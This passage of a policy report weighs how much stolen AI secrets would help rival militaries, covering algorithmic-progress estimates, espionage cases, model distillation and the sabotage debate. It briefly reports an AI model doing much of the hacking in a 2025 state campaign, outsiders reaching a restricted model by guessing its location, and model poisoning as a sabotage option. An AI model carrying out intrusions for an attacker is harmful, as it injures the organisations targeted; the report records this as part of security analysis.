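The rival can therefore match today's model in about 19 months without buying any chips. By then the leader will have a better model, so the rival stays 19 months behind if neither side's compute grows. If both sides increase training compute fivefold a year, which is RAND's estimate for frontier models, the lag shrinks to about seven months.

If the rival's techniques are also 12 months behind the leader's, it would need 31 months to match today's model with constant compute. Stealing everything the leader knows would cut this to 19 months. Theft cannot give the rival techniques that the leader has not discovered, so it cannot make up for a shortage of chips unless the rival adds good ideas of its own.

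The fivefold gap is illustrative. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, but no single American company owned the rest. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A tenfold gap would take 27 months to offset.

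The eight-month figure is itself uncertain. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 2 to 22 months, which would put the answer for a fivefold gap anywhere between 5 and 51 months. Newer estimates are mostly faster:

- *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by the testing organisation METR. The required compute fell about 3.5-fold a year.
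- Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale and found a sixfold fall, with estimates from 1 to 50.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho also led the original study.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold for developers who are catching up with a level that others have already reached.
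- *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives only 1.6-fold when the training data and the size of the model stay fixed.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to offset a fivefold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms only, same data and model size | 1.6× | 41 months |
| Main training run, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 19 months |
| Length of tasks completed | 3.5× | 15 months |
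| 38 tests on one scale | 6× | 11 months |
| Ho's best guess, all training | 10× | 8 months |
| Developers catching up | 16–60× | 5–7 months |

The estimates differ partly because the studies count different things. The original study left out improvements made after the main training run, which have since become much more important. MIRI's estimate describes followers, which would include a state that steals from a leader. However, followers have already reached those speeds by legal means and by copying, so the estimate does not show how much theft would add.

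Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that developers with better algorithms may also choose different amounts of compute, so a study that cannot observe algorithm quality may credit progress to the wrong cause. Ho accepts that the true rate of algorithmic progress could be much slower than his team estimated.

For a state with few chips, the most doubtful assumption is that an insight is worth the same at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) compares transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, at various sizes and finds that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. From these results, Epoch AI's essay estimates a 6.3-fold compute saving at 10¹⁵ calculations and a 26-fold saving at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the saving grows smoothly between those points, a developer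 with a fifth of another's compute gets about half the saving.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the gains from different insights overlap. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency, but the combined techniques produced a 7.9-fold improvement, so a thief cannot multiply the reported gains of each stolen technique to get the total. They extrapolated from small experiments to training runs about 100,000 times larger, so their conclusions about frontier models are tentative. If those conclusions hold, stolen insights help a state with many chips more than a state with few, and the 19-month figure is too optimistic for the rival.

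Techniques that reduce training compute matter little for a drone. An engineer can train a detector with three million weights on very little hardware, so cutting that compute fivefold would save almost nothing.

### Training data, code and chip designs

Developers' training data may be worth more than the public debate suggests. The gap between the 1.6-fold estimate and the higher ones is consistent with Ho's view that much of the measured progress came from better data, not better algorithms. Epoch AI's essay reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions of dollars on data, including simulated environments in which a model attempts tasks and software scores the results.

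The most useful of these to steal for military purposes would be simulated computer networks built to train models to hack. A state could train an open-weight model on them without having to design realistic networks and reliable scoring itself. Ordinary training text would be much less valuable, because most of it came from the public internet. The method for choosing which text to keep is more valuable, and a thief could copy it without taking the ten terabytes of text.

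Code puts an insight in a form engineers can use at once, but it transfers less easily to different chips than the insight does. Most developers write for Nvidia chips and Nvidia's software platform, CUDA. The software for Chinese chips is error-prone, poorly documented and unstable, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Chinese engineers who stole training code would have to adapt it before they could run it on domestic chips.

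Code that runs trained models faster would help any state with few chips. If it doubled the speed, about 1,150 advanced chips could handle the American military's peak use, instead of roughly 2,300. Many such methods are already public, so a thief would gain only the secret method's advantage over the best public one.

Chip designs are the slowest secret to use, because the thief needs a factory that can make the chip. Epoch AI expects the Chinese manufacturer Huawei to have an eleventh of Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, and Nvidia to get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Together, those gaps would put Huawei's total compute at about 1% of Nvidia's. A stolen design that completely closed the ninefold gap would raise that to about 9%, but it would close only part of the gap because Huawei is also limited to older manufacturing processes. The Council on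 Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's.

### Which applications need which secrets

No public study has compared how much different stolen secrets would improve a weapon, so the ratings below are inferences from how each application works. A rating of "weak" means the entry depends on an extra assumption, such as that an unpublished method is better than the public ones.

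| Application | Frontier weights | Algorithmic insights | Developers' data and code | Chip designs | What it needs most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone guidance | Little | Some (weak) | Little | Some (weak) | Labelled combat video |
| Underwater autonomy | Little | Some (weak) | Little | Some (weak) | Seabed charts, reliable machinery |
| Sonar classification | Little | Some (weak) | Little | Little | Recordings of submarines |
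| Finding launchers, tracking missiles | Little | Some (weak) | Little | Some (weak) | Satellites, images of real targets |
| Cyber tools | High | High | High | Some (weak) | Models, access to targets |
| Intelligence analysis | High | Some | Some | Some (weak) | Intercepts, accurate databases |

A frontier model is far too large for a drone's computer, but it could label images to train the small model that runs on the drone. If a person needs 30 seconds to label one image, a million images take about 8,300 hours, or four people working for a year. A large model could do a first pass in much less time. Open-weight models could also do this, though, and a general model may fail on hard cases, such as a tank under a net. Ukrainian developers already build on free vision models, but they are short of footage.

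Secret AI methods could help underwater vehicles by saving battery power. If the processor uses half of the power that the vehicle's electronics draw, and a secret method halves the processor's power use, range would rise by about 21% under the range formula for these vehicles. This would be useful, but a bigger hull or a denser battery could add more range. A chip that draws less power would also extend range, and a factory with older equipment might be able to make one.

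Sonar has a more basic shortage, of training examples. In Soti and colleagues' tests, a much larger network classified ships no better than a small one, so techniques for training larger models would probably not help. A method for learning from very few examples might help, if an AI company had one that navies and universities lacked. It could also help with launcher detection, which has the same shortage. Missile-tracking satellites could benefit from better ways of running models on small processors.

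Cyber work is the clear exception, because any technique or data that improves a model also improves the hacking tools built on it. Chip designs help there only indirectly, by affecting how many models a state can train and run.

Frontier model weights would be very useful for intelligence analysis because much of the work involves text. The gain would be largest for a state without a strong model of its own. China can use DeepSeek or Qwen, so stolen American weights would help it only to the extent that they are better than those models.

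Hacking tools are therefore the application on Ladish and Heim's list that gives a state the strongest reason to break into an AI developer. A well-informed spy service seeking to improve uncrewed vehicles or submarine and missile detection would usually look elsewhere first, but a badly informed one might start with AI developers.

### Military secrets and where they meet AI secrets

Battlefield footage, recordings of submarines and the software on board weapons belong to armed forces and their contractors, so they are a separate target from an AI company's secrets. Stealing them can help a thief in two ways.

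A thief can use stolen military data and models to build a similar system or to defeat the one they came from. A navy that stole recordings of American missile submarines could train its own classifier on them. If China obtained American recordings of its own Jin-class submarines, its engineers would learn which frequencies give the submarines away and could quiet the pumps that produce them. An army that extracted the detector from a captured drone could test paint, nets and decoys against it until the detector's score fell below the threshold for a detection. Encrypting the detector on board the drone delays this testing.

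Combat data also goes out of date. Footage of Russian vehicles becomes less useful as crews change their camouflage, and a submarine's sound changes when the navy refits it. A thief who wants to keep a classifier current therefore needs continuing access to new data, and a single large theft is not enough.

When engineers train a general model on military material, its weights hold both kinds of secret (the developer's techniques and patterns from the military data). Unit 8200, for example, trained a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. A model can sometimes reproduce passages it trained on, so someone who stole the weights might learn what the unit had been listening to.

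Any frontier model weights installed on the Pentagon's classified networks are another copy to protect, though those networks are probably better guarded than a company's own offices. Engineers who support the models there may learn which tasks the military uses them for and where the models fail.

An AI company can also produce a military secret by running its own model, as happened in 2026 with unpublished discoveries about encryption. A written method for breaking a cipher may be short enough to memorise, but it stops working on new messages once the targets change their encryption.

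## What states have done to obtain AI secrets

A spy service that wants better drones or submarine detection would do best to steal from armed forces and their contractors, and the clearest cases of state theft have targeted them. There are fewer public cases of theft from AI developers, and nobody has shown a military motive in the best-documented ones.

### The drone makers, 2011 to 2013

Ladish and Heim cite a Chinese campaign against American drone companies as a precedent. Beginning in 2011, hackers emailed people who worked on drones and attached PDF and Word files containing malware, some with titles such as "Boeing_Current_Market_Outlook_2011_to_2030.pdf". The American security company FireEye discovered the campaign and named it Operation Beebus.

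The claim that the hackers targeted "more than 100" companies appears to confuse attacks with companies. Ladish and Heim took it from Muehlhauser's list, which cites a 2013 Motherboard article by Pasternack. That article reports that 123 of 261 attacks targeted US drone companies. FireEye counted only attacks on its own customers in 2012, according to TahawulTech's *Chinese malware targets US drones*. The number of victims was probably much smaller than 100. Wong's *Hacking U.S. Secrets, China Pushes for Drones* (2013) reported that the hackers targeted at least 20 contractors. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fresh Operation Beebus attack targets military drone technology* gives FireEye's April 2013 count as more than 20 targets, including academics with military funding.

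The choice of targets suggests a military motive. UAS Vision's *China's Two Year Campaign to Hack American UAS Technology* reports that the hackers began with large defence contractors, then picked out firms that specialised in drones. FireEye linked them to the Comment Crew, a group that another security company, Mandiant, identified as part of Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. China's foreign ministry said that China does not sanction hacking and is itself a victim of it. The army wanted the technology. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Ray, 2017) cites Chinese military analysts who ranked unmanned systems with the steam engine, the tank and the aeroplane.

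A FireEye manager, Darien Kindlund, believed the hacking campaign was "largely successful", but Motherboard found it unclear how much access the hackers had to American designs. China's Wing Loong drone closely resembles the American Reaper, but it first flew in 2007, before this campaign began, and engineers can copy a shape from photographs. In 2013 Wang Yangzhu, a drone specialist at a Beijing university, rated the automation of Chinese drones at five or six out of ten and called engines the greatest obstacle. China's biggest success came in commercial and recreational drones, where the company DJI held 70% of the market by 2017. Ray attributes DJI's share to reliable basic models, frequent new ones and price cuts.

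### Other thefts from armed forces

Thefts of other military technology follow the same pattern. CSIS's *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022) lists a 2007 breach in which Chinese hackers stole data on the F-35 fighter. Ladish explained in his talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that the hackers entered through less secure companies in the supply chain and used that access to reach others. AI developers have the same weakness because they also depend on many suppliers, including cloud providers and software makers.

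China's Ministry of State Security stole plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile and "signals and sensor data" from a US Navy contractor, according to Mondaq's *An Explainer on the Latest Reported Chinese Theft of US Defense Information*. The theft, which The Washington Post revealed in 2018, is closer to military AI because a navy needs this kind of data to train a sonar classifier, but it is unclear whether the data included recordings of submarines. In *APT40*, Plan, Fraser and colleagues (2019) describe a Chinese state-sponsored group that had targeted engineering and defence organisations since at least 2013, especially those working on maritime technology, and conclude that it was supporting the modernisation of China's navy.

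A state can also examine captured hardware. In 2011 Iran obtained an intact American RQ-170 stealth drone, and a team of Chinese experts visited the following year to inspect it.

### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to his personal cloud account, and in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded them to his own computer. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the files covered Google's AI chips, a custom networking card and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. They did not include model weights. Prosecutors' figures for the number of files ranged from more than 500 to more than 1,000, and the evidence at trial included more than 2,000 pages.

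Soon after Ding began copying files, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that mentions experience with Google's computing platform and adds, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Late that year he also applied to a Chinese government-backed programme that funds technology specialists. Prosecutors said that while he was promoting Zhisuan in China, an intern used his badge to make it look as if he was at Google's office.

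In January 2026 a jury found a former Google engineer guilty on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the theft as for the benefit of China. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the evidence was insufficient to prove this and threw out the seven espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

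Timing partly explains the ruling, because Chhabria considered what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, and Ding applied to the government programme months later. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". At sentencing in September, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The maximum terms for the original 14 counts added up to 175 years, but Ding received one day less than a year, still above the usual range of zero to six months.

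The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage convictions. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up investor MiraclePlus and on three companies linked to MiraclePlus. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said that the country's AI achievements have "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

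The reported charges and sanctions do not mention a military use. An army could eventually use a platform for training large models, but that is true of almost all AI infrastructure.

### Break-ins at AI and chip companies

Early in 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report. Executives learned of the breach by April 2023 but did not announce it. The public found out more than a year later, when two people described it to the Times.

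OpenAI's executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, according to Verdict's *Hacker stole OpenAI’s internal AI details in 2023*. No public evidence confirms or contradicts this. A spy seeking algorithmic insights might have targeted the same forum, because researchers often discuss ideas before they write code.

Amateurs have also broken into important companies. In 2022 a group called Lapsus$, which Ladish described as not far from a gang of teenagers, stole source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords from the chip company Nvidia. They got in by tricking people, without any advanced hacking tools. In April 2026 Fortune reported that members of a Discord chat group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability, reportedly by guessing its location. A national intelligence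 service could presumably have done the same.

Several cases involve chip manufacturing. South Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with passing processes for making memory chips to ChangXin Memory, a Chinese manufacturer. Advanced memory is one of China's main shortages in AI hardware, but the charges concerned commercial production.

Some analysts think states have already done much more. Arnold (2025) writes in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that Chinese intelligence services are "very likely" targeting American AI laboratories. He cites FBI warnings, the Ding indictment and a report in which the consultancy Gladstone AI judged that Chinese spies probably already had access to important secrets, including weights. This is an inference from China's abilities and past conduct, and Arnold names no stolen model. The AI-run Chinese campaign of 2025 targeted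 large technology companies, but Anthropic did not name them, so outsiders cannot tell whether any was an AI developer.

### Distillation

A company can copy some of a rival model's abilities without breaking in, by training its own model on that model's answers. The company does not obtain the original's weights or code, and it still needs chips for training.

Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, found that the practice of training Chinese models on the outputs of US models had spread from universities into industry. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and produced 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen further. A former Alibaba engineer told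 Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American companies' AI models on an "industrial scale". Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), describes billions of tokens extracted through millions of requests since at least late 2024. According to the report, the companies used a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", to get round American developers' regional restrictions. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among their engineers.

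Distillation seems to play a narrower role than the agencies described when they called it the core of the companies' development strategy. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Ten billion distilled tokens, which would cost $150,000 at an assumed price of $15 per million, would be only 0.07% of that. Distilled answers are therefore more likely to matter in the later stages of training, when a small number of good examples can have a large effect.

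The advisory also contains an error in its dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released them in August and September 2025. DeepSeek kept updating V3 after its first release, so the error may be in the period rather than the models. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, but OpenAI published that model's weights under a licence that allows almost any use, so training on its answers bypasses no restriction.

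The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, a weaker claim than that it ordered them. According to Reuters, Chinese policy documents promote distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through manufacturing, but contain no instruction to distil American models.

There is little sign of a military purpose either. DeepSeek's targets included legal tasks, creative writing and question answering, and the agencies presented the harm as a threat to American technological leadership. The nearest link to weapons is coding, since Moonshot took software-engineering skills from American models. According to the agencies, it used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model that British and American officials tested for its ability to build exploits.

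Distillation is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to train competitors. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts, which are probably easier to prove in court than the theft of a model's abilities. At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some collection of model outputs could amount to intellectual property theft. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it did amount to theft, but made no concrete commitments. A spokesperson for China's embassy later called the September accusations a "deliberate attack" on the country's AI industry (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*).

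The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources were unnamed, and both sides have an interest in the answer. Developers could measure the effect by training the same model with and without the American examples, but no such comparison seems to be public for the companies' main models. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

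Companies also build on each other's models legally. In 2023 the Chinese start-up 01.AI topped a ranking of open models with a system that used technology from Meta's LLaMA, according to The Straits Times' *China's rush to dominate AI comes with a twist*. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that by July 2026 prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models.

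### How states guard their own AI knowledge

China treats its AI specialists as holders of secrets. In February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials worried that the travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress. They also feared that the United States might detain someone and use the case in negotiations, so the advice was not only about spying. A few weeks later The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

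Both governments have also tried to control exports of AI knowledge. In 2020 China added recommendation algorithms to the list of technologies that companies need permission to export. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. American and British agencies gave the 2026 discoveries about encryption much stronger protection by keeping the methods secret.

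### American, Russian and Israeli collection

The best-documented American operation against a Chinese technology company is the NSA's hacking of Huawei, which now makes China's leading AI chips. In March 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the agency had broken into Huawei's servers and copied emails and source code. It was looking for links between Huawei and the Chinese army, and for ways to spy on networks that used Huawei's equipment.

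In 2022 Chinese authorities accused the NSA of stealing more than 140 gigabytes of data from Northwestern Polytechnical University, which conducts research on drones and underwater vehicles. If the accusation is true, the theft closely resembles the Chinese campaign against American drone makers. President Obama's 2014 directive barred American agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a commercial advantage, but allowed them to do so for national security, which would include collecting secrets about military AI.

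Russia is short of chips, and in July 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked for the chip companies ASML and NXP to three years in prison for passing sensitive chip information to Russia. In 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian intelligence had read senior employees' emails and later gained access to some of the company's source code. Microsoft said the hackers had first looked for what the company knew about them, so AI was probably not their aim.

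The closest public case for Israel concerns security software. In 2015 the Russian company Kaspersky found spyware on its own network and said the intruders wanted information about its technology. Press reports later attributed the intrusion to Israel, which has not confirmed it.

Most public cases involve collection by China, partly because American institutions publish the most. US prosecutors file detailed indictments, and American security companies advertise their discoveries. Chinese companies rarely disclose thefts from them, and no government announces its own successful thefts. Published cases are therefore a poor measure of how much each state collects, though American spies may have less reason to steal Chinese models because several of the best are free to download.

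### What the public cases can show

| Case | What the collector took | Route | How it came out | Evidence of military motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drone makers, 2011–13 | Drone technology, extent unclear | Emails with malware | Security company's research | Strong |
| US Navy contractor, 2018 | Missile plans, sensor data | Computer intrusion | Press report | Strong |
| Google, 2022–23 | Chip and data-centre secrets | Employee | Prosecution | None shown |
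| OpenAI, 2023 | Details from employees' discussions | Intrusion into messaging systems | Press report | None; no known state link |
| Six Chinese AI companies, 2024–26 | Outputs of American models | Intermediaries, shared subscriptions | Government advisory | None shown |
| Huawei, reported 2014 | Emails, source code | NSA intrusion | Leaked documents | Partial: search for army links |

The table includes only cases that were detected and disclosed. Ladish compared leaked NSA target lists with public disclosures and concluded that most state intrusions never become public. In February 2024, he guessed that most AI laboratories could not reliably stop a well-resourced criminal group, let alone a leading intelligence service.

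There is no well-documented public case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights, but thefts could have happened without becoming public. If each theft had a 10% chance of becoming public, independently of the others, there would be a 35% chance that none of ten thefts had become public. That chance would fall below 5% only at 29 thefts. The lack of public cases is also what we would expect if no theft had ever happened, so Arnold's "very likely" depends on his assumptions about Chinese intelligence, not on known cases.

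Motive is even harder to establish. The CSIS list includes people who stole chip secrets to start a company that would have shared its profits with the city of Hangzhou and the province of Zhejiang. That theft served both private and government interests but had no military purpose. Under China's military-civil fusion policy, a secret stolen for profit may later reach the army through an ordinary supplier.

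In the drone and navy cases, the victims' work suggests a military motive, because missile plans have few civilian uses. The same inference doesn't work when the victim is an AI developer, because its weights would be equally useful to a rival company and to a spy service that wants a hacking tool.

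## How far military competition raises the value of AI secrets

Thieves already have commercial reasons to steal from AI developers, so military competition can only add to the already high value of their secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort attackers into five classes by the people and money behind an operation. A standard operation by a leading cyber power takes about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million, and the strongest states can run more than 100 of these annually. If one in five succeeds, an operation breaks even on a secret worth $50 million, which is less than GPT-4's estimated training cost, so a state could justify the attempt without any military use in mind.

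A top-priority operation takes about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion, and even the strongest states run only a handful. At the same odds of success, the secret would have to be worth $5 billion to justify spending $1 billion. Few secrets are worth that much to a single commercial buyer if competitors catch up within months. Military competition therefore probably matters most to whether a government makes an AI developer one of its few top targets.

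### Reasons to expect a higher value

Ladish and Heim's inference depends on what governments believe, and the American government publishes many of its views. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, according to an article in War on the Rocks. A foreign analyst who reads such orders will conclude that American leaders see frontier models as military equipment, however the models have performed in trials. Mistaken beliefs about the models' military value should fade as stolen models disappoint the people who asked for them, but this could take years. The same article reports that the Pentagon went from one cleared supplier of frontier models to eight without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate models. If the Pentagon cannot measure what a model adds, a rival that steals it will struggle to do so too.

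The second argument is that one general model serves hackers, intelligence analysts and weapons researchers, so a state can spread the cost of stealing it over several departments. Claude did much of the hacking in the Chinese campaign of 2025 and also sorted intelligence in Maven. The evidence is weakest for weapons research, where answers often have to be tested at sea or in flight. But open-weight models are just as general, so generality makes a stolen model more valuable only to the extent that it is better than the free ones.

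Insights can also make up for scarce chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several tests after training with about a tenth of the compute and budget. Better methods reduced the need for chips in this case, but it is weak evidence for the value of theft, because DeepSeek's engineers worked out many of those methods themselves. As the earlier compute calculation showed, a thief gains only the part of the leader's advantage that comes from technique. The argument that insights can make up for scarce chips applies much better to China, which has engineers and large developers, than to Russia.

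### Sabotage and the fear of a rival's lead

A government may also want to know about a rival's AI because it fears how the rival will use it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks.

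Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the reasoning. A state with sole access to such AI could invent and field weapons much faster than anyone else, and might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use the technology peacefully, so they would threaten to disrupt the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They say it describes pressures that states may soon face, and deny advocating attacks.

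The sabotage could escalate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cyberattacks and model poisoning and, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. Hendrycks and Khoja consider frontier projects easy targets because their data centres are too large and hot to hide underground. They write that an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves, would clearly warrant disruption.

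If this account is right, access to a developer's computers becomes more valuable to a spy service, which can use it for tampering as well as copying. Knowledge of a rival's progress also becomes more valuable, even to a state that lacks the chips to imitate the work. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

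Critics attack several links in this chain:

- **The size of the lead.** Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, examines the proposal and doubts that it would succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja report that he and Oscar Delaney put the United States and China only months apart, which makes a decisive advantage less likely. They reply that a recursion could turn a few months into a lead nobody could close.
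- **Observation.** According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), reliable observation of a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes a similar assumption behind threats to bomb data centres, that states can detect dangerous progress and stop it in time. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence.
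- **The incentive to stop.** Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival wrecks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still steer states towards less provocative methods.
- **Shared belief.** As *Against racing to AGI* points out, deterrence works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it. It would probably also be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would keep changing what a dangerous project requires.

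Other analysts question how much a state would gain by reaching AGI first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the race to an expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose that the United States instead become better able to withstand a rival's progress. A July 2026 RAND paper argues that states that lose the race could still pull ahead later if they manage risks better. If governments came to believe this, they would see a rival's lead as less of an emergency and feel less need to steal its secrets or sabotage its work.

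The sabotage argument concerns future systems, so it raises the value of frontier projects but adds little to the value of a secret about drone software. It matters in the near term because a government that fears for its missile submarines has reason to find out what a rival's AI laboratories can do, even if nobody has built a working submarine detector.

### Public models and rediscovery

The first counterargument is that much battlefield AI relies little on secrets. Ukrainian developers adapt free vision models and train them on their own footage. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, adds that the kinds of detection model usually fielded on drones have roughly stopped improving on leading tests. The best versions that fit on small onboard computers also perform about 30% worse than their laboratory counterparts. A secret method for shrinking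 models could narrow that gap, so the argument does not apply to every secret. But such a method would not supply the battlefield data that drones also need.

Stolen weights are less valuable while open-weight models trail the best closed models by only a few months, but that lag could grow. Chinese companies make many of the best open models, and American pressure on chip sales and distillation might slow them.

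Many insights also reach competitors without theft, as happened when other companies quickly imitated OpenAI's reasoning models. But known cases probably make secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Outsiders can tell how long a secret lasted only if someone notices its rediscovery, so the known cases would leave out a training trick that a company has used quietly for three years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some insights give an advantage for weeks and others might give one for years, but they do not estimate how many fall into each group.

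### Eight barriers to using what one knows

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer now at GovAI, argues that armed forces are often slow to use technology they already have. In a study for the Carnegie Endowment, he sorts the obstacles into eight groups, using autonomous drones as the example, and considers which ones a total war against an equal opponent would remove.

| Barrier | Example | Would total war ease it? |
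|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small onboard computers limit the models a drone can carry | Partly |
| Cultural inertia | The Army began pairing Apache helicopters with the ageing Shadow drone in 2014 and persisted until 2025 | Yes, after early resistance |
| Bureaucratic processes | The Replicator programme promised thousands of drones within 24 months and delivered hundreds | Yes |
| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force retiring the Global Hawk drone | Yes, among the first |
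| Industrial challenges | Chinese drones make up 90% of the US commercial market | Partly; shortages of batteries, rare earths and basic chips would remain |
| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout drone helicopter first flew in 2013, and the Navy could not use it operationally until 2019 | Yes, down to a minimum standard |
| Integration | In 2024 a warship captain facing Houthi attacks delayed an AI update because of doubts about using it in combat | Only a little |
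| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s waited up to an hour for clearance to fire | Only a little |

Stolen AI secrets directly affect only the first of these. Even proven equipment takes time to put into use in wartime. The United States agreed in May 2023 to the transfer of F-16 fighters to Ukraine, but the first jets did not arrive until August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months to fly them consistently. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps 2025) gives older examples, such as the laser-guided bombs of the Vietnam War, which were effective before they were widely used.

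The study covers the American military and draws on Steckler's own service and on interviews. Other armed forces may be faster. Ukraine has cut the time for testing and approving uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." The United States can also move quickly. Its LUCAS attack drone was flying in combat less than a year after the manufacturer won its contract, partly because engineers had copied the design from Iran's Shahed. A captured weapon can therefore be worth more than a secret about software.

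Steckler considers software simpler to build and scale when it is not tied to a vehicle. Maven is evidence for this, since adding language models reportedly made its targeting five times faster.

### Which side is right depends on three delays

Suppose a state can steal a secret in s months, or wait L months until something equivalent is public. It also needs B months to train crews, build vehicles and rewrite procedures, and it can start this work now with an older model. The new system is then ready after whichever takes longer, getting the secret or preparing for it, so theft brings it forward by

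gain = max(L, B) − max(s, B).

The table assumes that the theft takes one month.

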